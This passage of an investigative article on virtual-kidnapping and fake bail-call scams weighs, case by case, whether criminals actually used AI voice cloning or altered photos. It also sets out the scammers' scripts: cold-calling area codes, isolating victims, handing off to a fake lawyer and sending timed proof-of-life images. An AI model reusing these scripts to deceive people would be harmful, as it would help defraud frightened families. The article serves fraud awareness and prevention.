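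The reporting on AI is a bigger problem. Quigley states as fact that scammers used it to mimic the daughter, but the article's only support is the mother's recognition of the voice and general remarks about cloning from Erin West, founder of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock. ABC's headline two days later used the phrase "suspected AI", which is about as much as the evidence supports, although a photo caption in the same article calls the crime an "AI-generated kidnap scam". The Senate committee's witness list describes Del Mastro as a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam", but that label did not come from an investigation.

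### The script is older than the software

Nearly everything in Del Mastro's call was already routine ten years earlier. Kushner (2022), in *We Have Your Daughter*, an article for Insider, describes the method with the help of Erik Arbuthnot, who ran the FBI's virtual kidnapping investigations from Los Angeles:

1. The criminals choose an area code and work through its numbers. Arbuthnot speaks of a hundred failed calls for each one that succeeds.
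2. Whoever answers hears a child crying for help. This is usually a recording of a young woman the criminals know, who pretends to be a kidnap victim, and they play it to every family.
3. A frightened parent often says the child's name. The caller repeats it, and from then on he seems to know the family. If the parent also lets slip a surname or an address, he can look up the rest.
4. The caller forbids all other calls and messages, keeps the parent on the line, and directs them to a bank and a money-transfer office. He asks for a sum they can get hold of that day.

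American investigators were also unlikely to notice sums of a few thousand dollars, because they were looking for millions in drug money. Many of the callers were prisoners in Mexico with time to make cold calls all day. One of them, Ismael Brito Ramirez, spoke English with an American accent and had his girlfriend, Yanette Rodriguez Acosta, collect money in Texas. Her indictment in July 2017 led to the first federal prosecution for virtual kidnapping, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017). By then Los Angeles police knew of at least 250 such calls to the city's residents, who had lost about $114,000.

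Some callers researched their targets on social media first. Valerie Sobel, who paid $4,000 in 2015, heard her daughter's name, Simone, in the caller's opening threat, and then what she took for Simone screaming. Sobel told AP that she was convinced, and that she thought the criminals had obtained a recording of her daughter's voice, perhaps from a voicemail greeting, and altered it. Del Mastro came to the same conclusion in 2026. But in 2015 a convincing synthetic voice required hours of recordings, so Sobel was very probably wrong.

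Other parents were just as sure before voice-cloning tools became cheap and common. In AARP's 2021 podcast episode *Virtual Kidnappers Con Woman*, Charlotte Robinette recalls that the voice "sounded exactly like her" daughter, and says she knew how her daughter sounded when crying like that. In AARP's *Virtual Kidnappings Part 2*, from 2020, Kathie Gross used her daughter's name and asked the caller where she was calling from. The caller said she thought she was on the freeway and that there were no windows. Because the caller answered her question, Gross was probably listening to a live actor rather than a recording, but she was still certain that it was her daughter.

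A retelling can also make it seem that someone recognised a voice when they did not. Los Angeles police sergeant O.C. Smith got one of these calls around 2015, and in 2017 he told AP and the Los Angeles Times that he had not recognised the voice. He negotiated anyway because he couldn't risk being wrong. In Kushner's version five years later, Smith hears "his daughter" cry for help.

Scammers were still using the script in the month after Del Mastro's call. In KERO's *Delano woman loses $1,600 in virtual kidnapping scam* (2026), Leticia Mendoza of Delano, California, says a caller told her that her daughter had crashed into his car, seen drugs in it and wanted to call the police. The drugs resemble the cocaine in Del Mastro's case, which suggests a stock story. Local police had received 12 reports of virtual kidnapping since January, which they believed were connected. Victims had sent money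 in nine of those cases, about $25,000 altogether. The police thought the crying came from either an AI voice or a woman pretending.

### A clone, an actor or a generic recording

What would differ between these explanations, from the point of view of the person on the phone?

| | Cloned voice | Live actor | Generic recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the criminals need first | A recording of the daughter and her mother's number | A woman who can cry | One recording for all families |
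| Can the voice answer a question? | Not if it is a prepared clip | Yes | No |
| Do people without a daughter get the call? | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Can the voice say something new hours later? | Yes | Yes, if the actor is still there | Only if she recorded more lines |
| How many parents would recognise the voice? | Many | Few | Few |

The bottom row is weaker evidence for a clone than it looks. Most parents would not mistake a stranger's voice for their child's, but the public hears almost entirely from the parents who did. Suppose that a stranger's crying convinces one person in a hundred, roughly Arbuthnot's success rate. A gang that makes 5,000 calls would convince about 50 people, who could all sincerely report hearing their own child. The other 4,950 would hang up, and the public would rarely hear about their calls. Some real calls have reached people with no daughter, like the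 US Forest Service employee in AARP's *Virtual Kidnapping* who heard screams and a demand for $10,000 in 2017.

So if someone who paid says the voice sounded right, that does little to distinguish between the three explanations. It would be much stronger evidence if the number of people the same gang had called without success were known. The reports to the Delano police can't provide that number, because people who hang up at once have little reason to report the call.

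The details of Del Mastro's call are better evidence of whether the voice was cloned than her recognition of it. The man first asked who she was and referred to "your daughter". In both of her written accounts, he doesn't use Sarah's name before the voice comes on. To prepare a clone, he would have needed to know who Sarah was, find a recording of her, and connect her to the phone number of a mother with a different surname. Del Mastro doesn't know how he could have done this. Someone calling one number after another in an area code would have opened the same way. This isn't conclusive, because a criminal with a clone might also check that he had reached the right person.

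In both of her written accounts, the question about panic attacks came before the voice. That question prepares a mother for a voice that gasps, breaks and doesn't sound normal. This would help an actor most, but it would also help a clone that was poor at emotion. The words were "Mom", "sorry" and, in some of her accounts, "scared". Any daughter might say these words, and none of them was a reply to a question.

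The best evidence for a clone is the quiet, sad sentence the voice spoke four hours later. Del Mastro again recognised the voice immediately, and quiet speech hides a stranger's voice much less well than sobbing does. But by then she had spent four hours believing that these men had Sarah. According to her appeal, the man also dictated what she was allowed to say to her daughter, so the voice didn't have to respond to anything unexpected. An actor or a second recorded line could have been enough.

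The first voice could also have been a stranger's and the second a clone. A caller who starts with a generic recording and learns the daughter's name from her mother has hours to find a video of the daughter and clone her voice. Del Mastro's accounts neither confirm this possibility nor rule it out.

The opening of the call fits a cold call somewhat better than a prepared attack on this family, but the later sentence fits a cloned voice somewhat better than a stranger's. By May 2026, cloning was cheap and good enough to be a serious possibility, unlike in 2015, when Sobel paid. A confession or a seized computer could settle the matter. Martinez police told KGO in May that they were investigating.

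The voice persuaded Del Mastro, however it was produced. She writes in her appeal that she might have sensed something was wrong if she had not heard her daughter twice.

### Four minutes in Scottsdale

DeStefano's call came on Friday 20 January 2023 at about 4:55 p.m., according to Karimi's CNN report *‘Mom, these bad men have me’*. The Guardian's *US mother's call from kidnapped daughter was AI scam* (2023) and The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot* both put it in April. Local television first reported the story that month, which may explain the mistake.

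Jennifer DeStefano was getting out of her car at a dance studio in Scottsdale, where her 13-year-old daughter Aubrey was rehearsing, when she got a call from an unknown number. Her 15-year-old, Brianna, was 110 miles away with her father, training for a ski race. DeStefano nearly ignored the call but answered in case it was a hospital. A sobbing girl said, "Mom, I messed up." DeStefano asked what had happened, and heard a man tell the girl to lie down and put her head back. At first she pictured a stretcher on a ski slope. Then the girl cried that bad men had her, and the man came on the line. He demanded $1 million and said that if DeStefano told anyone, he would drug and assault Brianna and leave her in Mexico.

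DeStefano ran into the studio screaming for help. One mother called 911, and another took Aubrey's phone and tried to reach the family. DeStefano kept the man talking and muted the call when she spoke to the others. When she told him she did not have a million dollars, he lowered his demand to $50,000. She offered to wire it, but he objected that a wire could be traced. He said he would pick her up in a white van, with a bag over her head, and told her to bring the cash.

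By then the other mother had reached DeStefano's husband, who found Brianna resting in bed. Brianna came on the phone and told her mother she was safe. DeStefano accused the man of lying. He insisted that he still had her daughter, and she hung up. The call lasted less than four minutes, according to KGUN 9's *Mother falsely told her daughter was kidnapped in AI scam*.

While DeStefano was still on the line, she testified, the mother who had called 911 came in and told her the dispatcher knew of an AI scam that could replicate a loved one's voice. In the part of the 911 recording that Karimi quotes, the dispatcher calls it "a very popular scam" and asks about gift cards but doesn't mention AI, though she may have done so at another point. Either way, the dispatcher was recognising a familiar pattern of crime from a bystander's summary and could not examine the voice.

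Karimi reports that law enforcement had not verified the use of AI, but this caveat is missing from two Senate records. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for its 13 June hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists DeStefano as a victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". The next day, Senator Marsha Blackburn told the Senate as fact that criminals had cloned the girl's voice (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, in the Congressional Record).

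DeStefano has more specific reasons than most victims for thinking the voice sounded like her daughter Brianna's. She told CNN that Brianna is not a screamer and tries to hold in her distress, and that the crying on the phone matched this. Brianna's sister Aubrey also took the voice for Brianna's, although she had just watched their mother run in terrified.

However, the evidence against a clone is fairly strong. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies deepfakes, told CNN that as far as he knew, the software of the time could not produce the range of emotion in a terrified child's voice, though he would not rule it out entirely. It is also unclear which recordings the criminals could have copied. Karimi mentions a public Instagram account with videos from ski races, KGUN 9 reports private accounts with only pictures, and The Daily Wire mentions interviews for school and sports.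 An interview or a race video might have supplied enough speech to clone, but probably no sobbing.

The voice said nothing that required knowledge of Brianna. In Fox News' *Arizona mom terrified AI kidnapping scam tried to lure her*, DeStefano describes asking twice what had happened. The replies, "I messed up" and "these bad men have me", would have fit almost anything a worried parent might say. The voice then faded as though someone had pulled the phone away, and when DeStefano demanded to speak to her daughter again, the man refused. If the voice was a prepared clip, he would have had to refuse, and the clip could have been of anyone.

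The 2023 call therefore seems more likely to have used an actor or a generic recording, since an AI imitation would have required software that an expert in the field had not yet seen. FBI spokesperson Siobhan Johnson told CNN that the bureau had noticed no increase in virtual kidnappings since AI tools had spread, though that is weak evidence about any single call.

### Why one family paid

| | Del Mastro, 2026 | DeStefano, 2023 |
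|---|---|---|
| First demand | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Money lost | $5,400 | None |
| How the caller wanted it | Transfers to Mexico, in small amounts | Cash, in person |
| Where she was | At home, then driving between shops | At a busy dance studio |
| Who else was there | Her husband, later, under the same threats | Several mothers whom the caller did not control |
| Time on the line | About five and a half hours | Under four minutes |
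| Who rang the daughter | Del Mastro, when the caller told her to | Another mother, by way of the father |

DeStefano was no more sceptical than Del Mastro, and neither woman could have recognised the scam by listening more closely to the voice. During the call, a woman standing next to DeStefano told her that a 911 dispatcher had said it was a scam, but DeStefano did not believe it because the crying was so clearly Brianna's. She believed the kidnapping was real until she spoke to Brianna, and even then she asked repeatedly whether it was really her. Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, told ABC that she is usually very good in a crisis.

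DeStefano had people around her who could make other calls, but Del Mastro's caller made sure she had no such help. She told KGO that he asked whether anyone was with her, and ordered her not to speak, to get dressed and to get out of the house. This separated her from the one person who could have called Sarah while she stayed on the line. When Cicco later joined her in the car, the man on the phone was listening to every sound and threatening to kill them all. By then Cicco was caught up in the call himself and as frightened as she was.

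The case of a New Jersey father in 2021, whom Kushner gives the pseudonym Richard Mendelstein, falls between the two. Mendelstein drove off to fetch money after hearing a girl sob that kidnappers had taken her. His wife reached their daughter by phone at university, then checked by video because she feared that someone was holding a gun to their daughter's head. The family soon knew that the daughter was safe, but the caller had told Mendelstein not to take any calls, and he declined his wife's. Friends drove around town looking for his car. He had already wired $4,000 to Mexico City when he read a text from one of them.

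Someone therefore had to reach the relative and then get the news to the person on the phone. In the dance studio, this meant handing over a phone. DeStefano told KGUN 9 that she would not have come to the same conclusion so quickly without the other mothers.

The amounts the callers demanded also mattered. DeStefano could not have raised $50,000 in cash in the four minutes before Brianna was found. Del Mastro's caller may have asked for $20,000, but he first wanted a transfer of $2,500, and she had most of it. If he had insisted on the full sum, the couple might have spent the day trying to borrow it, and a friend or bank clerk might have asked why.

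Whether a mother could quickly confirm that her daughter was safe depended partly on luck. Brianna was in bed, with her father close enough to check. Sobel called her daughter repeatedly in 2015 and could not get through for hours. Sarah picked up when her mother called in the afternoon, but nobody can know whether she would have answered at 10:30 that morning.

Neither woman got much help from the police afterwards. Del Mastro did not expect to recover her money, because the recipients could collect the cash in Mexico within ten minutes. DeStefano testified that when she tried to pursue her case, the police called it a prank call. KGUN 9 reports that officials told her they could do little because she had not sent any money.

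## Accident and bail calls: Sharon Brightwell in 2025 and Gary Schildhorn in 2020

In an accident call, the caller poses as a relative who has injured someone in a car crash and is in custody. A second person then takes over, posing as a lawyer who is offering to help with bail. A parent who believes the story has no reason to resist, and may even call the lawyer back to ask what to do next. A fake kidnapper is openly hostile, so he has to frighten the parent and keep them on the line.

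Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, gave $15,000 in cash to a driver after an accident and bail call in July 2025. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a similar call in February 2020 and was on his way to the bank to get $9,000 when his son appeared on a video call. Both parents were certain they had heard their child. The criminals told almost the same story in both cases, although voice cloning had improved greatly in the five years between them.

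### A box of cash in Dover

Brightwell received the call on 9 July, according to Budimlich's *Sharon Brightwell*. A young woman, sobbing, said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving, and that the police had taken her phone. Brightwell believed the caller was her daughter, April Monroe. "I know my daughter's cry," she told the Tampa station WFLA, whose report appears in full in the AI Incident Database's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025).

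Then a man came on the line and said he was the daughter's attorney, or a public defender according to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. He wanted $15,000 in cash for bail and told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it could affect her daughter's credit. A mother's withdrawal does not affect her daughter's credit record, but the excuse gave Brightwell reason to think that misleading a bank clerk would protect her daughter. None of the reports mentions Brightwell being told to keep the story from her family.

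Brightwell put the money in a box and handed it to a "legal courier" who came to her house. She told FOX 13 that she felt sick as she watched the car pull away. Soon afterwards there was another call. The caller said that the unborn child had died and that the family, who were "Christian people", would agree not to sue in return for another $30,000.

The accounts of how Brightwell discovered the scam differ slightly. WFLA reported that her grandson was on the phone with a family friend, who then called Brightwell with Monroe, her real daughter, on the line. According to Monroe's fundraising page, quoted in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice*, the grandson was with Brightwell throughout, as panicked as she was, until Monroe, who had been at work the whole time, texted him on her lunch break. The text could have come before the call.

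Nobody has reported how long the sobbing voice spoke, but the few facts attributed to it would take well under a minute to say. The sobbing was the only explanation for any difference from Monroe's normal voice.

### Four calls in Philadelphia

Schildhorn's case is older but much better documented. He described it within weeks to a reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly lawyer nearly wired $9,000 to a stranger* (2020). In November 2023 he told it again to senators, in writing as Schildhorn (2023), in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, and aloud at the hearing, whose transcript is the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Modern Scams* (2024). He was driving to work when the calls began:

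1. A crying man whom he took for his son Brett, then 32, said he had hit a pregnant woman's car, might have a broken nose and was under arrest. He gave the name and number of a public defender, Barry Goldstein. Schildhorn promised to call Goldstein and then call back. "You can't, they took my phone," the voice replied.
2. Goldstein rang before Schildhorn had finished looking him up. He said that Brett had failed a breath test and that bail was $150,000, of which Schildhorn would have to pay 10% in cash. He supplied a case number and a telephone number for the court.
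3. Schildhorn called that number, and a man answered "Montgomery County Court House". The man confirmed that Brett was in custody and said the judge had just lowered bail to $90,000. The only available bondsman was away on a family emergency, but a lawyer could post the bond instead.
4. Schildhorn called Goldstein back, who agreed to post it for $9,000. Schildhorn was to take the money to a kiosk, which he later learned would have turned it into bitcoin. Goldstein was leaving for the airport in two hours, so there was no time to lose.

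Schildhorn told the senators that all this took two minutes. His written statement gives "a few minutes", and the Inquirer reported ten, which seems the most realistic for four conversations. He first had time to think after the calls stopped, while he was driving to the bank. He called his daughter-in-law, Kim, to ask her to tell Brett's office about the accident, and then a lawyer friend, who said it didn't sound right. Kim called the office, where Brett was at work. A few minutes later Brett called his father on FaceTime and pointed to his uninjured nose.

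In Schildhorn's oral account, "Brett" says about 60 words, which would take roughly half a minute. Schildhorn was reconstructing the words almost four years later, so the real call may have been somewhat longer or shorter. Crying and a broken nose both change how someone speaks, so either could have explained any difference from Brett's usual voice.

Schildhorn's account contains no demand for secrecy. Goldstein relied on urgency, which left Schildhorn free to call anyone from the car. He called Kim because he fully believed the story and thought Brett's employer ought to know.

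### Why a stranger does most of the talking

The relative's voice is the hardest part of the fraud to keep up, because the parent has been listening to the real one for decades. The criminals therefore use it only for the few lines that cause the panic, and leave all the explaining and bargaining to a fake lawyer whose voice the parent has never heard before.

In Schildhorn's calls, Goldstein and the court clerk answered objections that would have been hard to answer in his son Brett's voice. When Schildhorn heard about the breath test, he objected that Brett would never drink and drive. Goldstein answered that Brett had told him the same, and that an energy drink that morning might have caused the result. Schildhorn then told the clerk that he was a lawyer and could post the bond himself, an offer few parents could have made. The clerk replied that he was not the lawyer of record, and that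 changing this would keep Brett in jail overnight. A prepared clip could not have dealt with either objection, and an impostor answering live in Brett's voice could easily have used a wrong word or forgotten something Brett knew.

The line about the phone explains why the call comes from an unknown number and gives the parent a reason not to try the relative's own phone, where the real person might pick up before the handover.

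Scammers can also use one convincing fake lawyer on any number of families, whatever their children sound like. After the Inquirer's article, 20 to 25 people from around the country called Schildhorn to say that they too had heard from Barry Goldstein and lost money. Schildhorn replied "It works. Why not?" when a senator asked whether the man was still using the same name.

For comparison, TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'*, published in September 2026, quotes a man on X who got a call in which no second speaker took over from the familiar voice. The caller sounded like his wife and wanted a credit card number to pay for petrol, but his wife was at home with him and drives an electric car. He kept the caller talking and noticed a "weird cadence" in the voice. He must have listened more closely because he already knew the call was false, but he also had far more speech to judge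 than Schildhorn or Brightwell did. The replies came so quickly that he suspected a person was using a voice filter. He did not record the call.

In some versions of the scam, strangers call before the supposed relative does. The News-Gazette's *Emotional Extortion* describes a couple in Lexington who first heard from a man or woman claiming to be a police officer, who gave a badge number. A supposed attorney then told them that bail would be $16,000 and that the pregnant woman in the other car might lose her baby. In the third call, they heard a voice they recognised as their daughter's. By then they knew whose voice to expect and why she would be upset, so the voice could convince them even more easily.

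Handing the victim over to a supposed lawyer is a risk for the criminals, because the victim can look the lawyer up. FOX 26's *71-year-old Houstonian loses $15K to AI voice cloning scam* reports that a father named Lafkoff had already made four cryptocurrency deposits when "Michael Steele" called to ask for more. Lafkoff went to the real public defender's office, which had no Michael Steele. In Schildhorn's case, the supposed lawyer was called Goldstein. Schildhorn, who by then knew about the scam and was pretending to go along with it, told Goldstein that he could not find him in Martindale-Hubbell, a directory of American lawyers. Goldstein promptly sent a listing for a well-regarded attorney. Schildhorn assumed that the listing was forged, though the criminals may have used a real lawyer's name.

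### Was Brett's voice a clone?

Schildhorn inferred that the scammers used AI. He had no doubt that the voice was Brett's, and when he asked himself how the criminals had got hold of it, cloning was "the only conclusion I can come up with". Senator Bob Casey, who chaired the hearing, introduced him as someone who had heard "a voice clone of his son". By then his inference was being treated as fact in the public record, as Jennifer DeStefano's also was that year.

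Schildhorn's memory of the voice counts against a clone. He told the Inquirer that it was "his voice, his cadence, using words that he would use," but the criminal chooses the words a clone speaks. If the words sounded like Brett's, either the criminals knew how he talked, which is unlikely, or a frightened father heard what he expected to hear. Schildhorn acknowledged to the paper that the crying could have masked discrepancies.

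When Schildhorn said he would call back, the voice also told him at once why he couldn't. A clip prepared in advance could have included that line, since most parents would offer to call back, but it would have needed lucky timing, whereas a live actor could have replied easily.

The date of Schildhorn's call also affects how likely it is that the voice was cloned. Voice cloning existed in early 2020. The ABA Journal's *Eckert Seamans lawyer warns about voice fakers* mentions researchers who had made a near-perfect clone from less than five seconds of speech, and a 2019 British case in which criminals apparently used AI to imitate a chief executive and obtained $243,000. But a calm executive's voice is easier to fake than a weeping son's. In 2023, three years after Schildhorn's call, Hany Farid still doubted that software could produce the emotions DeStefano described.

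The Federal Trade Commission received 20,232 reports in 2019 of criminals posing as a friend or relative, according to figures the Inquirer obtained, but said it had received only a "very small handful" of complaints involving AI voices. Few victims at the time would have thought of AI, so the second number is surely too low. Even so, criminals were plainly fooling thousands of families without it. Michael Levy, a former head of computer crime prosecutions in Philadelphia, had never seen an AI voice scam, though he would not have been surprised by one. The Inquirer's source for the claim that these scams were increasing was a marketing executive at a company that sells protection against scam calls, and he could not quantify the trend.

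In the Inquirer's account, the voice opened with "Dad, it's me, Brett", which suggests that the criminals had done some research and already knew the son's name, though Schildhorn's testimony does not quote the voice giving a name. Callers who don't know the name can wait for the parent to supply it, as the kidnapping callers did. This evidently happened to Terry and Elva Holtzapple, a Pennsylvania couple in a video that Casey played at the hearing. The voice sobbed "mom, mom, mom", and the mother answered, "Leanne, Leanne, what is the matter?" Even if Schildhorn's caller did know the son's name, a name and a father's phone number are far easier to find than a usable recording, so the caller was very probably an actor.

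The police never investigated the voice. Philadelphia police told Schildhorn that they would not get involved because he had lost nothing. The FBI told him that it knew of the scam, but that the callers used untraceable phones and nobody could recover bitcoin once it was sent. A detective in Lower Merion, the suburb where Schildhorn lived, searched for Goldstein's number and found nothing. The Inquirer's reporter called the number a week after the scam, and "Barry" answered. He said he was a public defender in many states and called himself the best attorney in the country. The number no longer worked two days later.

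### Was April Monroe's?

By July 2025, there was little technical reason to doubt that scammers could copy a relative's voice. In March, Consumer Reports had shown that a stranger could do so using cheap products and public recordings. Monroe's family thinks the criminals used videos from Facebook or another social network, which is possible.

But the evidence that they did so is hardly better than in Schildhorn's case. WFLA and FOX 13 present the cloning as fact in their headlines, but both rely on Brightwell's certainty that she heard her daughter. Monroe writes on her fundraising page that the clone "sounded exactly like me", but she was at work during the call and no recording is known, so she must have been relying on her mother's description. The reports don't mention whether the grandson heard the voice, which would make him a second witness. The family reported the crime to the Hillsborough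 County Sheriff's Office. FOX 13 noted that detectives were investigating and had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, and that officials had said only in general terms that such scams were becoming more sophisticated and harder to trace.

The reports disagree about the telephone number, which limits its value as evidence. WFLA says it looked like Monroe's, but in FOX 13's version the caller said she was using a different number because her phone had been confiscated. If the criminals deliberately imitated Monroe's number, they knew who she and her mother were before they called, and they could well have looked for a recording too. Both reports could be right if the number was only similar to Monroe's, with the same area code and perhaps the same next few digits. Scammers who spoof caller ID often use numbers like that without knowing anything about the family. Two of the three numbers that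 called Schildhorn also appeared to be local.

A second Hillsborough County woman, Karen Bush, came forward after seeing WFLA's report. She had nearly fallen for the same scheme on the same day as Brightwell, according to *Second Hillsborough County Woman Nearly Tricked Out of $15,000* on Ground News, which collects coverage from other outlets. Two such calls in one county on one day suggest that a gang was working through the area, perhaps because it had a driver there. One woman who could cry convincingly could have made both calls, and the only evidence in the reports of a separate voice clone for each family is how sure the mothers were. A clone is a real possibility in Brightwell's case, unlike in Schildhorn's, but an actor would explain the facts equally well.

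### The same call in June 2026

The most recent dated case of this kind is from Ontario, Canada, in June 2026. Money.ca's *An Ontario dad lost $6,000 to a fake 'son' call* reports that a man identified only as Neil got a call from someone who sounded exactly like his son Brian. The caller said he had been in a serious car accident and was facing charges for using a phone while driving. A supposed lawyer then took over and said Brian would spend the night in jail unless Neil paid $6,000. Neil paid, and told CTV News that at the time he really thought the caller was his son, according to a 16 June story by CP24 (2026).

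Neil's case adds little to the evidence about AI, because it too depends on a parent's recognition of a voice. It is more useful as an example of how closely these calls repeat one another. Schildhorn's call in 2020 also included a night in jail, and Brightwell's also included a driver using a phone. In the other cases, even the sums hardly vary. Ten per cent of the first bail figure Schildhorn heard was $15,000, the same amount that the criminals demanded from Brightwell and from two of the families in the Senate video. The callers in Philadelphia, Dover and Lexington all mentioned a pregnant woman. This detail makes high bail believable, and in Dover the criminals used the supposed death of her baby as a reason to ask for more.

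Steve Weisman, a lawyer who writes about scams, told the same Senate hearing that criminals had been making family emergency calls for about 14 years, since around 2009. A gang could replace its actor with cloning software and keep the same script, so the script is a good way to recognise the fraud but doesn't reliably show whether the voice was acted or cloned.

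## Altered photographs and video sent as proof of a kidnapping

An accident call usually leaves the parent with nothing to examine. Sending a picture is riskier for the criminal, because the family may be able to keep it and study it. Some virtual kidnappers send pictures anyway, and the FBI's announcement of 5 December 2025, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping*, describes how they do it.

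### A text, a threat and a picture

The criminal copies photographs of someone from social media or another public site and alters them to serve as proof of life. The criminal texts a relative, claims to have kidnapped the person and demands a ransom, often threatening serious violence if the family doesn't pay immediately. The criminal then sends a photograph or video that looks genuine, sometimes in a timed message that soon disappears, which limits how long the family can inspect it.

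A criminal who works by text needs no actor or convincing accent and can threaten several families at the same time, whereas Deborah Del Mastro's caller spent five and a half hours on her alone. But a parent who is reading messages can still phone the child, as the FBI advises everyone to do before they consider paying. The criminal therefore has to rush the parent instead of keeping them on the phone, and a picture that is about to disappear adds to the pressure.

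The FBI also recommends taking a screenshot or recording of the picture. Some messaging apps block screenshots of timed pictures, but a second phone can photograph the screen.

### Where the word "AI" came from

The FBI's announcement refers to "altered" media, which would include a face pasted onto another body with ordinary editing software, and does not mention artificial intelligence. Writers covering the announcement added the references to AI. Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* (2025) appeared the same day and attributed the AI claim to the bureau in its headline. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the scams "AI-assisted" five days later (Schneier (2025), in *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams*). The Seattle station KIRO 7 described "AI-powered" kidnappings and cloned voices, and listed odd lighting and backgrounds among the flaws to look for. It cited both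 the FBI and local law enforcement, so some of these additions may have come from the latter. Security Affairs, a news site, kept to the FBI's wording.

The reporters' inference is reasonable, because AI is now the easiest way to make such a picture and faking a video by hand takes a lot of work. Matt Horton, an FBI agent in Florida, also discussed AI images in these scams in Action News Jax's *Fake photos, real fear*. But the announcement is weak evidence of how often criminals use AI, because the flaws it lists could come from either AI or manual editing.

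The FBI gives no number of cases, so its warning doesn't show how common the scam is. Horton knew of none reported in Jacksonville, though he said the crime had occurred in other cities. He also said the bureau could not release a real picture from an investigation, so outsiders can't check what the FBI's examples look like.

Schneier guesses that the scam rarely succeeds and that criminals will automate it for that reason. This seems plausible, since most of the older kidnapping calls failed too, and software can send texts far faster than a prisoner can dial. A reader disagreed in a comment on his post, saying that many people would fall for it.

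### Missing tattoos and wrong proportions

According to the FBI, families who closely compare the pictures with confirmed photographs often find inaccuracies, such as missing tattoos or scars and incorrect body proportions.

Such flaws arise for two reasons. One is a lack of information. Software that makes a new picture of someone works from the photographs it has and from what it has learned about people in general, and it must invent whatever the photographs leave out. If a man wears long sleeves in all his public pictures, they won't show the tattoo on his forearm, and the software will probably draw bare skin. If the pictures show only his head and shoulders, the software will give him a likely build, which may be too tall or too thin. Pasting his face onto a stranger's body produces the same errors.

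The other reason is that a weak image model may lose or redraw a scar that is plainly visible in the source, or get the length of an arm wrong. The lighting and background errors that KIRO 7 mentions are also of this kind. Better models make fewer of these mistakes.

Better models therefore do not remove the first kind of flaw, and a tattoo that has never appeared in public remains a fairly good test. But current image tools accept several reference pictures at once, so a family that has posted hundreds of photographs may have revealed every visible mark. A criminal can also avoid the problem by covering the captive with a blanket or cropping the picture at the neck. One of the mock pictures that Action News Jax showed Horton was of a man with his hands tied and a blindfold covering much of his face. Horton called it "very believable".

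There is little direct evidence that people miss the flaws. Action News Jax showed AI-made hostage pictures to parents in Jacksonville, and every parent it interviewed at first believed they were real, but the station does not say how many it interviewed. The pictures were also not of their own children, so the parents could not have used the FBI's test, which depends on knowing the person's body. A mother might do much better with a picture of her own son, or much worse because she would be terrified. Horton, who said the picture "doesn't have to be perfect," expects fear to determine whether people notice the flaws.

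In a warning about a 2024 case, South Korean police had already advised people to keep pictures and recordings out of public view because even experts found it hard to judge a deepfake by eye, according to The Asia Business Daily's *‘I Kidnapped Your Daughter’... Beware of Kidnapping Scams Using Deepfake*.

A missing scar is good evidence that an image is fake, but finding the scar in the right place does not prove a kidnapping. In April 2023 the parents of a 19-year-old student in Singapore, who were in China, received a video of her in torn clothing with her hands tied. The video was real, so every detail of her body was correct. The Singapore Police Force (2023) found that scammers posing as Chinese police had persuaded her to film it by saying it would help them lure and arrest members of a syndicate. They had also told her to isolate herself and stop communicating with others, so she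 might well not have answered a call from her parents. Officers traced her within six hours of the report.

A schoolboy in Uttar Pradesh, India, who had gaming debts staged his own kidnapping and used AI-generated pictures of injuries to demand money from his father, according to the OECD's *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026). That account is a machine-written summary of news reports, so it is weak support for the detail about AI, although a son could supply as many photographs of himself as the software needed.

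### Few cases, and fewer confirmed ones

Cases of strangers using a faked picture of a relative are hard to find, and in most of them no investigator has publicly confirmed that AI was used.

The South Korean case has the firmest official statement. In October 2024 a foreign criminal group sent a couple a video of their daughter, who was travelling in Korea, in which she seemed to be a captive pleading for help. The parents contacted their consulate and the Korean police and lost nothing. The National Police Agency said the criminals had synthesised the daughter's face with deepfake technology. It did not explain how it knew, but it had more evidence than investigators had in any of the voice cases, because it could examine the video and ask the daughter whether she had ever been in that room.

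American police have been more tentative. The City of Pocatello's *Pocatello Police Department Warns Public About Virtual Kidnapping for Ransom Scams* (2025) concerns three reports in the Idaho city of a man who claimed that he belonged to a cartel and had kidnapped the family's child. The police wrote that the scammers "may be using" AI to make images, video and audio, but did not say that any of the three families had received a picture.

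In Calgary, Canada, Shelby Erickson had been searching for her sister Deeanna since June 2025. On 23 December someone wrote to her on Facebook, claimed to have Deeanna and demanded $10,000 in bitcoin. The sender included a picture of what looked like Deeanna tied up in a van. Erickson called the police and says she learned later that day that the picture was fake. Global News' *Scammer uses AI image of missing woman in attempt to extort money* (2026) and CTV News both describe it as AI-generated, but neither quotes the police as saying so. The detective both interviewed, Leonard VanWoudenberg, spoke about extortion in missing-person cases and the growing use of AI in extortion generally.

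Erickson posted the picture online, and many people told her it was obviously AI. She replied that it looks different after countless sleepless nights. The commenters also knew it was fake before they looked, because she had said so when she posted it.

The case closest to live video impersonation of a relative occurred in Indore, India. A schoolboy left home on 2 February 2026 and did not return, and his family posted his photograph and a phone number on social media. The next day his parents got a video call showing a captive boy who looked like their son and a man with his face partly hidden, making stabbing gestures with a knife. They paid 102,000 rupees, roughly $1,100. On 4 February the boy contacted a friend. He had gone to a temple in Rajasthan after his father scolded him.

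The police said that deepfake technology "may have been used", according to Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2026). Two days later, Free Press Journal's *Indore DeepFake Scam* (2026) treated the use of deepfakes as settled, although the new findings were about the telephone and the money: a British number that the callers had faked, a SIM card from Haryana and a cash withdrawal in Bihar. These findings don't show how the criminals made the boy appear to be on the call. They could have animated the posted photograph and played the clip into the call, used live face-swapping software to put his face on an accomplice, or shown another boy of about the same size in bad light. Neither report mentions the boy speaking, so there is little basis for choosing between these explanations.

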